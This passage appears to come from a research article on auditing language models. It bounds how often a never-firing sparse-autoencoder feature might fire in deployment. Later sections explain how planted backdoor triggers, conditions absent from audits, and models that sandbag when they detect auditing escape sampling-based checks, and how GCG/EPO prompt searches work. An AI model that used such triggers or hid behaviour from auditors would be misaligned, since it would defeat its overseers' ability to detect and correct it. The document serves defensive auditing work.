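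An auditor would face the same problem if F later served as an alarm for some dangerous behavior. Using 3 in 10,000 as the false alarm rate would make any real alarm look less credible than it should. The auditor should use an upper bound when the danger is a high firing rate, and use the whole range of plausible rates in any other calculation.

### What the bound allows in deployment

If users hold 100 million conversations a day with a popular service, and those conversations resemble the audit documents in content and length, a bound of 3 in 10,000 allows F to fire in up to 30,000 of them every day. To lower this to one a day, the auditor needs a bound of $10^{-8}$, which requires 300 million documents in which F never fires, three times the day's traffic.

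For any $N$, it takes $3N$ silent conversations to show that F should fire at most once on average in the next $N$. A feature that fires at that maximum rate still has a 63% chance of firing at least once in those $N$ conversations. Showing that this chance is at most 5% takes about $60N$ silent conversations.

A uniform prior gives a direct formula for future firings. Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over the posterior gives $(n+1)/(n+N+1)$ as the probability that F stays silent for another $N$ documents, so

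$$\Pr(\text{at least one firing in the next } N) = \frac{N}{n+N+1}$$

This is about 1 in 10,000 for a single new document, 50% for another 10,000 documents, and 99.99% for a day with 100 million conversations. The last figure reflects the prior more than the evidence about F. A uniform prior assigns zero probability to $p$ being exactly zero, which implies that every silent feature, even a dead one, will eventually fire. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance for another 10,000 documents is 29% instead of 50%. The formula is more useful over horizons about as long as the audit than over horizons ten thousand times longer.

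Tuyl and colleagues point out a related mistake, treating three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future sample. Under the uniform prior, the feature has a $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%, chance of firing on more than three documents in a second set of 10,000, which is above the intended 5%. The future count varies by chance even when $p$ is known, so its upper limit has to be higher than $n$ times the upper bound on $p$.

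### The same problem in safety-critical software

The same arithmetic applies to testing safety-critical software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as flight controls, for which designers required a failure probability of around $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails once in $10^{10}$ hours on average. The average wait for the first failure is therefore over a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

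They also examined two ways to avoid the wait. One is to extrapolate from how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs. In one test program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would require running it for about 340,000 years.

The other is to build several versions of a program, have them vote, and multiply their failure probabilities, which is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Modest testing can't establish independence either. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint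 failure, even if that rate were a thousand times what independence predicts.

If F fires on at most 3 documents in 10,000 and an output filter misses at most 1 harmful response in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives 3 in 10 million. This is a valid bound only if the filter is no worse on documents that make F fire. An auditor who has never seen F fire has no such documents on which to check this.

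Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* after considering several kinds of evidence. Testing, good engineering practice and models of redundancy each had limits, and even combined they fell short of some real requirements by orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by that argument but corrected others who had cited it as setting a fixed limit such as $10^{-4}$. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for.

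They also noted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts then concern things other than the number of tests, such as whether the test equipment and the judgment of each result can be trusted. This applies well to language models, because an auditor can run documents in parallel and needs only a comparison with the threshold to decide whether F fired. Running three trillion tokens would be expensive, but it would not take a million years. However, the service also processes text quickly, so an auditor with a hundredth of its computing power would have to run documents for 300 days without F firing to show that F should fire at most once in a single day of use. The more documents the auditor runs, the more the conclusion depends on whether they resemble what users will send.

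Staged release partly avoids the wait. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars, in which operators limit early use and expand it as failure-free operation accumulates. An operator could record F in the same way, with the advantage of using real traffic as the trials. F is less likely to fire during a stage that is small relative to the total so far. Under the uniform prior, F has a 91% chance of firing during the next stage if that stage has ten times as many conversations as all earlier ones combined. The chance is 9% if it has one tenth as many.

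### Choosing F from a million features

The bound so far assumes that the auditor picked F before the audit, but the auditor computed a million features and noticed F because it never fired. A feature with a firing probability just above $3/n$ has a 5% chance of never firing in the sample. With a million such features, about 50,000 would never fire in the sample, and the auditor would give a false bound for each.

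A joint claim, that every silent feature in the dictionary fires with probability at most $u$, needs a larger bound. Let $M$ be the number of features. A feature with a firing probability above $u$ is silent with probability less than $(1-u)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nu}$. The chance that at least one such feature is silent can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most $Me^{-nu}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives:

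$$u = \frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{n} = \frac{\ln(20{,}000{,}000)}{n} \approx \frac{16.8}{n}$$

For 10,000 documents, the joint bound is 16.8 in 10,000, or 0.17%. Bringing it back down to 3 in 10,000 would take about 56,000 documents. The bound holds even if the features aren't independent, which matters because features in a dictionary often fire together. Because the bound grows with the logarithm of the dictionary's size, a dictionary ten times as large adds only 2.3 to the numerator.

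If the auditor cares only about F, a second sample is a better remedy. They use the first 10,000 documents to choose F and a fresh 10,000 to test it. Because they didn't use the second set to choose F, 3 in 10,000 is a valid bound if F doesn't fire there either. Testing every feature that didn't fire in the first set still requires a joint bound, but over fewer features. With 20,000 of them, roughly the number expected from the dictionary that Templeton and colleagues checked, the numerator is 12.9.

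### How often silent features fire as a group

Adding up the individual upper bounds gives a very pessimistic bound for a whole dictionary. If each of 20,000 silent features fired on 3 documents in 10,000, a new document would activate six of them on average. The features that did fire allow a much better estimate of this average.

Consider the features that fired in exactly one document of the audit set, and suppose there were 400. Now imagine that the auditor had drawn one more document, for $n+1$ in total. A feature that fires in exactly one of these documents is equally likely to do so in any of them, because the order of independent draws carries no information. The chance that its one firing falls in the last document is therefore $1/(n+1)$, and in that case the feature was silent until then. The expected number of silent features that fire in the next document is the expected number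 of such one-time features, divided by $n+1$. In symbols, with $p_i$ for the firing probability of feature $i$ and $N_1$ for the number of features that fired in exactly one document of the audit set:

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n = \frac{E[N_1 \text{ in } n+1 \text{ documents}]}{n+1} \approx \frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{400}{10{,}000} = 0.04$$

This is the Good–Turing estimate. If previously silent features fired one at a time, about one new document in 25 would activate one. Adding up the bounds gives six such activations per document, which is 150 times as many. But the Good–Turing figure is an estimate, so it could be too low or too high.

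The estimate's accuracy depends on where the 400 firings happened. If they came from 400 different documents, the estimate is fairly precise. If 390 came from a single page in a language that appears nowhere else in the sample, the estimate depends mostly on that page having been sampled, and another audit set of the same size might give 10 firings instead of 400. The auditor should count the documents that contain firings before using the estimate.

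Dividing 0.04 by the 20,000 silent features gives an average firing probability of 2 in a million, but F's probability may be far from the average. Every silent feature might fire on 2 documents in a million, or 19,600 of them might be dead while the other 400 fire on 1 document in 10,000. Both cases would produce about 400 features that fired once. If no other features contribute, about 4 features would have fired in exactly two documents in the first case and about 200 in the second. Over another 10,000 documents, about 396 silent features would fire in the first case and about 253 in the second. The auditor can use these counts to judge which mixture is more plausible, but can't tell from them which silent features are dead.

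## What the bound says about dormant and trigger-dependent features

The upper bound on F is 3 in 10,000 documents whatever F responds to. F may be a training artefact that no text can activate. It may respond to a natural concept that few documents mention, such as a single species of beetle. It may need a condition that no audit document meets, such as a date in the future. Or somebody may have trained the model to react to a secret phrase, and F may respond to that phrase. The consequences for deployment are very different, but an audit of 10,000 documents would probably find F silent in every case:

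| What makes F fire | Example firing probability per audit document | Chance of silence in 10,000 documents | Firing in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (artefact) | 0 | 100% | Never |
| A rare concept | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | About as rare as in the audit, if the texts are similar |
| A condition missing from the audit | 0 | 100% | Possibly constant once the condition holds |
| A secret three-token phrase | 8 in $10^{12}$ | Over 99.9999% | As often as people who know the phrase use it |

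Silence is likely in every row, so observing it barely changes the relative odds of the rows. Evidence about how silent features arise is more useful.

### Features that die during training

Some SAEs have many dead features because of the activations they were trained on. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, a language model, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a protein structure predictor.

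They traced the difference to the average activation vector, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. Before training, the biases are zero, and a feature's pre-activation splits into a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Suppose one number in the activation vector is close to 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a feature's encoder weight for that number is −0.01, the number contributes about −10 to the feature's pre-activation on every input, and variation in the other numbers is too small to bring the total above zero. A feature with a weight of +0.01 fires on every input. The feature that never fires receives no training signal through its encoder weights, so they don't change. In a TopK SAE, a feature with a positive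 pre-activation can also die because the same features have larger pre-activations on every input.

Simon and colleagues measured the imbalance by $\gamma$, the length of the average vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. The expected share of features that start with a negative pre-activation on all $N$ sampled activation vectors is $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is roughly the expected largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation with actual death rates before training of 0.82 for death from negative pre-activations and 0.89 for death by TopK. Subtracting the average vector from the activations reduced the dead share at the start of training from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

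In the formula, the share of features that count as dead also depends on the sample size. With $\gamma = 3$, increasing the sample from 100,000 vectors to ten million raises $C$ from 4.26 to 5.20 and lowers the dead share from 7.8% to 4.2%. Nearly half of the features that look dead in the smaller sample would therefore fire somewhere in the larger one. The formula assumes that activations are normally distributed. Real activations sometimes have heavier tails, and Simon and colleagues found that an occasional extreme input then activates a feature that the formula counts as dead.

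Researchers could train an SAE with no dead features for every language model they tested, so the auditor shouldn't assume that F died this way. The auditor can check by measuring $\gamma$ for the layer and seeing whether F's encoder direction points away from the average activation.

Large dictionaries raise a different difficulty. The three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had very different shares of features with no activity over ten million tokens:

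| Features in the dictionary | Share silent over ten million tokens | Features that fired |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

Templeton and colleagues expected better training procedures to reduce these shares, which suggests that many of the silent features were failures of training. But the sample size stayed the same, and larger dictionaries can hold features for rarer concepts. Their rule relating concept frequency to dictionary size implies that the largest dictionary is more likely than not to have a feature for a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens. If mentions were independent, a sample of ten million tokens would miss such a concept 43% of the time. The 65% probably includes both dead features and rare ones, in unknown proportions.

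A feature can also fire rarely without having any apparent meaning. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model and reported the results in a comment published with their paper. He found no dead features, but more than half of the dictionary fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare features had the same encoder direction but different decoder directions, and a single input activated 95% of them. The shared direction appeared again when he trained with a different random seed, which suggests that it reflects something in the model, but he couldn't interpret it. When he trained a new SAE whose features had to avoid that direction, another cluster formed around a different one.

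An auditor could compare F's encoder direction with those of the rarest features that did fire. If F matches a cluster like Nanda's, it's more likely to be a by-product of training than a detector for something specific. It could still fire, perhaps together with thousands of others on the same strange input.

### Rare concepts and missing conditions

If F responds to a rare concept, more text from the same source will eventually activate it. A concept found in 1 document in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300,000 documents. The bound describes this case well because a concept missing from the audit, such as a beetle, should be about as rare in similar traffic as in the audited text.

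Some natural features are so narrow that they resemble triggers. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a sequence of nearly all-or-nothing features that seem to memorize part of the legal phrase "merchantability or fitness for a particular purpose". Nobody planted these features. The phrase appears in the headers of popular open-source licenses, so the model probably saw it many times in training. Finding that F fires only on one exact string therefore wouldn't by itself be evidence of a backdoor.

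More text from the same source doesn't help if the source lacks the condition that activates the feature. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An audit set collected in 2026 may include a few novels set in 2032, but probably nothing that would lead the model to detect that year as the current one. A feature that depends on this detection could stay inactive on ten billion documents and then fire in every conversation for a year. The audit's bound would still be correct for 2026 documents.

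Auditors can supply only the conditions they think of, for example by changing dates, adding tools or running conversations longer than 1,000 tokens. The dictionary may not help them notice the others. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that if catastrophic inputs are rare, the SAE's training data probably contains none, so the SAE may not learn features that are informative about them. In that case, the model's response to a condition the auditors missed might not show up in F or in any other single feature.

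### The arithmetic of a trigger

A trigger is a condition someone chose, usually so that ordinary use would not meet it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$ possible three-token strings. If every token were drawn uniformly at random, a particular string would start at a given position with probability $8 \times 10^{-15}$. A 1,000-token document has 998 possible starting positions, so the probability that it contains the string is about $8 \times 10^{-12}$. For the whole audit set, the probability is about 8 in 100 million.

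| Trigger length | Probability per position | Probability that 10,000 documents contain it | Documents for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | nearly 1 | 150 |
| 2 tokens | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.004 | 7.5 million |
| 3 tokens | $8 \times 10^{-15}$ | $8 \times 10^{-8}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 9 tokens | $5 \times 10^{-43}$ | $5 \times 10^{-36}$ | $6 \times 10^{39}$ |

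The nine-token row corresponds to a real model, Gaperon-8B, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines. During initial training, the makers of this open language model planted a harmless nine-token Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French.

These figures are only a guide, because real text isn't uniform. A trigger made of common words in a common order would appear far more often than they suggest, while three unrelated rare tokens might never occur together on the web.

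The choice of corpus can matter much more than its size. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report that triggered examples make up about 0.02% of the data mixture they used for Gaperon, which matches the model's training mixture. If that share holds for documents, a sample of 10,000 documents from the mixture would contain two triggered ones on average and have an 86% chance of containing at least one. Ten thousand ordinary web pages would almost certainly contain none. An auditor with access to the training data should therefore sample from it, even if the deployed model will see different text.

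Random sampling is likely to find a trigger only if it appears in a large enough share of the data. If a corpus of a billion documents held 100 triggered ones, a sample of 10,000 would have only a 0.1% chance of including one. An auditor can't assume the share will be large enough, since a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, cited by Antoun and colleagues, examined how few poisoned samples can be enough. A model may also fail to learn a planted trigger. The training data for the Apertus models contained 50 triggered conversations, each repeated twice, but the released models didn't respond reliably in early tests by Antoun and colleagues, who suggest that there may have been too few examples.

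A history of safety training is weak evidence that F isn't part of a trigger mechanism. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), as Antoun and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have triggered behavior and showed that it could survive standard safety training.

### What backdoors look like inside a model

Researchers who know a trigger can check which features respond to it. Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on two Gaperon models. They compared prompts containing the trigger with ordinary translation requests and with samples of training data from which they had removed the trigger. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts on which it fires with the share of its firings that occur on triggered prompts. A score of 1 means the feature fired on every triggered prompt and on none of the comparison texts.

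Several features in the larger model reached 1 or came very close. In an audit of text without the trigger, a feature like that would look exactly like F.

Whether a dictionary contains such a clean detector depends on the layer and on the SAE's training data. For the French trigger, the best scores with JumpReLU SAEs were:

| Triggered share of SAE training data | Layer 15 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
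| About 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.296 |
| About 1% | 1.000 | 0.868 |

When Antoun and colleagues removed the trigger from the SAE training data altogether, the best French scores were 0.82 at layer 15 and 0.17 at layer 26. They describe this as an approximation of a blind audit, in which the analyst suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. A real blind audit would be harder, because the researchers still used triggered prompts to pick out the best feature. A blind auditor would have the same feature somewhere in the dictionary but no obvious way to tell it from thousands of other quiet ones.

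A feature that detects the trigger may also play no part in producing the behavior. One feature on the output of layer 15's attention component scored 1.0 for detecting the French trigger. Adding its direction to ordinary English prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the SAE's selected trigger features didn't stop the model from switching to French on triggered prompts. Removing a selected set of features from the residual stream at the same layer reduced the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. If F were the attention feature, a proof that it never fires in deployment would show that nobody had used the trigger, but preventing F from firing wouldn't disable the backdoor.

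A backdoor might not need any silent feature. Earlier work on Gaperon, which Antoun and colleagues build on, found that the triggers take over components the model already uses for language. In the final layer, the highest-scoring French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on triggered prompts. Antoun and colleagues interpret it as tracking the choice of French as the output language. Such a feature would fire often on an ordinary audit set containing some French, so auditors would not list it as a suspicious silent feature. Looking for a familiar concept at the wrong point in the model can fail too. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that simple classifiers trained to identify the current language from the activations still gave English throughout the middle and late layers after the trigger.

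Other evidence suggests that different backdoors share features. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, ran a clean model and several backdoored versions on the same triggered prompts and recorded which SAE features changed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. They then tested these features on backdoors not used to select them. Suppressing one of the five reduced the success of a sentiment-misclassification backdoor by 96%, and of a backdoor that gave harmful advice when the prompt named a particular country by 79%. But for a backdoor installed by editing weights directly, suppressing any one of the five reduced success by at most 42%.

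This is promising for auditors because the SAEs were already public, so the features were available before anybody knew about these backdoors. But the method for finding these features needs a known trigger and a clean copy of the model. An auditor could adapt this method by training a harmless backdoor into a copy of the model and checking whether F fires on its trigger. If F fired, that would suggest it is part of a mechanism that backdoors share. If it didn't fire, it could still respond to a different kind of backdoor, and the extra training might have changed when F fires.

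### From the audit distribution to deployment

Let $A$ be the set of documents that make F fire, $D(x)$ the probability of document $x$ in the audit distribution, and $Q(x)$ its probability in deployment. If every document in $A$ that can occur in deployment can also occur in the audit, then:

$$Q(A) = \sum_{x \in A} \frac{Q(x)}{D(x)}\,D(x) \;\le\; M \cdot D(A), \qquad M = \max_{x \in A} \frac{Q(x)}{D(x)}$$

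$M$ is the largest factor by which any firing document is more common in deployment than in the audit. If the feature never fires in $n$ audit documents, the 95% upper bound on its firing rate in deployment is about $3M/n$.

Suppose 1% of audit documents are code and deployment raises this to 20%, with no other changes. If F fires on code, $M$ is 20 and the bound rises from 3 to 60 in 10,000. The auditor's only evidence about code is the roughly 100 code documents in the audit set, so F could fire on as many as 3% of code documents. Code is one fifth of deployment traffic, and 3% of one fifth is 0.6%, which gives the same bound of 60 in 10,000.

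$M$ depends on which documents make F fire, which the auditor doesn't know, so the safe choice is the largest ratio over every document that could occur in deployment. Comparing broad categories such as code and email can underestimate this ratio, because the mix within a category may also change. If code becomes 20 times as common and one programming language becomes 10 times as common within code, a feature for that language needs $M = 200$. If a document can occur in deployment but not in the audit, $D(x)$ is zero, $M$ is infinite, and the inequality gives no bound, as with a feature triggered by the belief that it is 2032.

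When somebody chooses the input, $M$ has no upper limit. If a person knows a text that makes F fire and sends it every time, then $Q(A) = 1$. The inequality then requires $M \cdot D(A) \ge 1$, so $M$ is at least $1/D(A)$. For the three-token phrase in uniformly random text, that is about $1.25 \times 10^{11}$. A rarer trigger raises this minimum proportionally, so a smaller firing probability in the audit gives no protection against this person.

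If a fraction $a$ of conversations comes from people trying to make F fire and the rest resembles the audit set, the chance that F fires in a random conversation is at most $(1-a) \cdot 3/n + a$. If $a$ is one in a million, the second term exceeds the first once the audit has more than about three million documents. Beyond that point, adding documents lowers the bound only slightly, and reducing $a$, for example by limiting who can use the system, lowers it more.

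### Auditing on a wider distribution

The Alignment Research Center suggests changing the audit distribution so that it includes dangerous inputs with at least a small probability. One way is to add noise to the training data. In the limit of more noise, the distribution becomes uniform over all inputs, which includes every dangerous one. Another way is to treat a red team, the people trying to provoke bad behavior, as a random process that generates inputs, and estimate how likely it is to succeed. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe the goal as a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability to any possible deployment input.

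Suppose the auditor identifies ten kinds of input that deployment may contain, such as dated conversations, long agent transcripts and code, and draws each audit document from one of the ten, chosen with equal probability. If deployment is any mixture of the same ten sources, $M$ can't exceed 10. The upper bound on F's activation rate in deployment is then $30/n$, so protecting against any change in the mixture takes ten times as many documents. This seems clearly worth doing for conditions the auditor can name.

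Covering every possible input takes many more samples. Let $W$ be the wide distribution. If document $x$ makes F fire, the firing probability under $W$ is at least $W(x)$. To rule out every document, the auditor therefore needs an upper bound on the firing probability that is smaller than the smallest probability $W$ gives any document. With $K$ possible documents, that smallest probability is at most $1/K$, so the rule of three requires at least $3K$ samples. Running each document once would take only $K$ runs and would give certainty. For texts of 1,000 tokens, $K$ is about $10^{4699}$, so neither method is possible.

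Between these extremes, the auditor has to trade realism against coverage. If each document consists of 1,000 random tokens, the auditor needs about $3.8 \times 10^{11}$ documents, or 375 trillion tokens, to include a particular three-token string with 95% probability. But F might activate only when the string appears in a sensible conversation, which random tokens don't provide. Inserting three random tokens into each ordinary document keeps the context realistic but tests only one string per document instead of 998, so the auditor needs about a thousand times as many documents.

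Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability from the network's structure rather than rely on plain sampling. *Competing with sampling*, an account of its work in 2025, gives a simple example. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is $10^{-18}$. Observing it directly would take around $10^{18}$ samples, but measuring the three conditions separately and multiplying their probabilities takes about three million. This estimate assumes that the conditions are independent. A model trained to recognize a three-part trigger might well violate that assumption, because its response to one part could depend on the others.

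A wide input distribution causes another problem when the target is a feature rather than a catastrophe. Wu and Hilton note that such a distribution will give false positives unless the definition of catastrophe is so demanding that a model can't meet it by accident. Firing is not that demanding, since F's activation only has to exceed a threshold, and random tokens may well produce activation vectors unlike any that real text produces. If F fires on gibberish, the auditor learns that F isn't dead and may get a clue to its meaning, but still has to find out whether any realistic input makes it fire.

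Even a well-designed wide distribution misses some inputs. Alignment Research Center gives the example of a system that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle it expects somebody to solve eventually. The auditor can't write the solution down, and a random process would essentially never generate it. The problem is worse if the model can tell tests from real use, because F may respond to signs of real use that every audit document lacks.

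## Searching for an input that makes the feature fire

An auditor can try to construct a text that activates F instead of waiting for a random document to do so. Unlike random sampling, this search uses what the auditor knows about F, specifically its encoder direction and bias. The search alters a text one step at a time, keeps the changes that raise F's pre-activation, and continues until F fires or the computing budget runs out.

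The search has to follow the pre-activation because F's activation has been zero on every text so far.

### Gradient ascent on images and token replacement on text

Researchers first used this kind of search on image networks, where they call it activation maximization or feature visualization. They start from random noise and compute a gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the feature's value would rise as the pixel got brighter. Then they adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the value, and repeat:

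$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \eta\,\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, z_F(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the image, $z_F$ is the pre-activation, and $\eta$ is a small step size.

Text can't be adjusted by small amounts, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", but the gradient can still help in choosing replacements. Each position in a text can be represented as a list with one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for all the others. The gradient of the feature's pre-activation with respect to this list gives every token a score. If the current token scores 0.2 and another scores 1.7, replacing the current token with the other should raise the pre-activation by about 1.5. This estimate is reliable only for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so the search has to run the new text through the model to measure the actual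 change.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, used this estimate to search for texts that activate chosen parts of a language model. They started from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that Zou and colleagues had developed for finding prompts that defeat a model's safety training. GCG tends to produce gibberish, so Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text. For a prompt $t$, their method maximizes

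$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, C(t)$$

where $f(t)$ is the value of interest (for F, the pre-activation) and $C(t)$ is the average cross-entropy per token, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much natural-sounding text matters. The best weight differs between features, so their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), tries eight weights at once:

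1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each.
2. Compute the gradient for each prompt, which scores every vocabulary token at every position.
3. At each position, list the 512 tokens with the most promising scores.
4. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one token with a random choice from the list for that position.
5. Run all 256 copies through the model and, for each of the eight weights, keep the copy with the highest $L_\lambda$.
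6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all the prompts except one and continue from that one, which helps the search escape dead ends.

One run tests 76,800 prompts and takes about 200 seconds on a single graphics card.

### What these searches have found

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an open language model. One neuron responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Using EPO, they found that it also responded strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", and even more strongly to odd combinations such as "i.e. for example". Finding these by searching a corpus would take a great deal of text. The best EPO prompts that were about as predictable as ordinary text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 500 million tokens of the Pile, a public text corpus.

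*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) applied EPO to 205 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It also introduced two variants in which a second language model periodically rewrites the prompts or fills in the words around the most important tokens. For 95% of the features, standard EPO found an input that activated the feature more strongly than the strongest known corpus example. GPT-4o did so for 17%, using each feature's label and strongest examples but without access to the network's internal numbers. The auditor could not give GPT-4o a label or strong examples for F.

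*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tests a search method on 486 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. The method first grows several groups of prompts by adding tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. It then replaces tokens in these prompts, choosing some replacements using gradients and others from the language model's predictions. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features and than EPO on 78.6%.

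The two comparisons give opposite results for the older methods. EPO beat GCG on 92% of features in ContextBench, while GCG beat EPO on 63% in the tests by Cardoso and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. In ContextBench, Graham and colleagues counted only prompts within a range of cross-entropy typical of human writing, which excluded most of GCG's output. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations and let GCG work on six separate prompts. Their scoring is closer to what the auditor needs at first, because gibberish that activates F still proves that F can fire. They also found that a heavier fluency penalty lowered the activations GCG reached. It seems sensible to search without the penalty first, then look for more natural versions of any successful prompt.

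Search results also depend heavily on chance. When Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "example" neuron from different random starts, the highest activation in each run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. With a firing threshold of 5, only some of those runs would have succeeded. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated GCG from identical starting prompts, the final activations still typically differed by a fifth of the highest corpus activation. One failed run is therefore very weak evidence that no input makes the feature fire.

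All the SAE features in these two comparisons had already fired on some corpus. Graham and colleagues left out features that fire on fewer than 1 token in 100,000. A feature at that limit would be active on about 100 tokens in an audit set the size of F's, so their success rates don't describe silent features. The closest evidence comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who got many supposedly dead features to fire without using gradients. Their prompts, built from the tokens that a feature promotes or suppresses, would be good starting points for a search on F.

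### When the pre-activation gives no direction

Suppose F fires only on one three-token phrase, and each correct token noticeably raises the pre-activation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a search needs at most 50,000 trials for each token, or 150,000 in total. Two runs of EPO test about as many prompts, and this search wouldn't need the gradient.

Now suppose the pre-activation doesn't change until all three tokens are in place. A prompt with two correct tokens scores no better than a prompt with none, so the search would keep those tokens only by chance. It would have to try up to $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ phrases. Even if every 12-token prompt contained ten untested phrases, testing them all at EPO's speed would take about 1,000 years on one graphics card.

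Graham and colleagues tested searches on this kind of trigger. They trained three copies of a Gemma model to answer science questions incorrectly when the prompt contained a password: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". The searches optimized prompts to make the wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, but neither recovered the longer ones. Graham and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of any signal until the whole phrase appears.

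Their explanation is plausible, but the zeros are weak evidence for it. They report scoring 50 randomly chosen outputs per method. Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8%, which is higher than the rate for the one-token password. The arithmetic for the three-token phrase is a better reason to expect long passwords to be hard to find.

A different target can make the search much easier. In another Gemma model, the trigger was any system log suggesting that someone was auditing the model. EPO failed to find such texts when it tried to maximize the model's wrong answers. Graham and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on known examples of the trigger and had EPO maximize the internal direction that the classifier used. The resulting prompts produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. F's pre-activation might be just as good a target if F responds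 to parts of a trigger. But the auditor has no examples of inputs that make F fire, so they can't train a classifier in the same way.

In practice, the pre-activation is rarely perfectly flat, but its gradient can still mislead the search. Cardoso and colleagues checked which of GCG's suggested replacements raised a feature's activation. Successful replacements were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking, although the largest gains came disproportionately from near the top. A search can also get stuck on a prompt that no single replacement improves, even though changing two tokens together would. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word made of two tokens, where replacing either one alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation.

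The auditor should therefore record both whether F fired and how the pre-activation changed during the search. If the pre-activation stayed near −5 through thousands of replacements, the search was probably little better than random guessing.

### What a found input proves

A single text that makes F fire proves that F is not dead, however the auditor found it, and anyone with the same model and SAE can check this by running the text once. The text also gives a first clue to F's meaning. The auditor can see which tokens F depends on by replacing each token in turn and measuring how far the activation falls, as Thompson and colleagues did.

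Finding an input that makes F fire gives almost no information about how often F fires. The firing probability is at least the probability of drawing that text, but this can be extremely small. If documents were 12 tokens long and every token were random, it would be about $4 \times 10^{-57}$. The input is more useful as a starting point for importance sampling, which can use such inputs to estimate the firing probability. Wu and Hilton adapted GCG's token replacement for this purpose on transformers with one, two and four layers.

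Searches often produce inputs so unnatural that we can learn little from them about ordinary use. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied Inception-V1, a network that recognizes objects in photographs. For each object class, they synthesized an image that strongly activated the class's output unit, then compared the activations it produced in earlier layers with those produced by real photographs. Through about the first two thirds of the network, activations for photographs of the class were about as similar to those for the synthesized image as to those for photographs of other classes. The network therefore reached the same output largely through different intermediate activations. In ResNet-50, another image network, they also built units that didn't activate on any training image but did on synthesized ones, without changing the network's accuracy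 on ordinary photographs.

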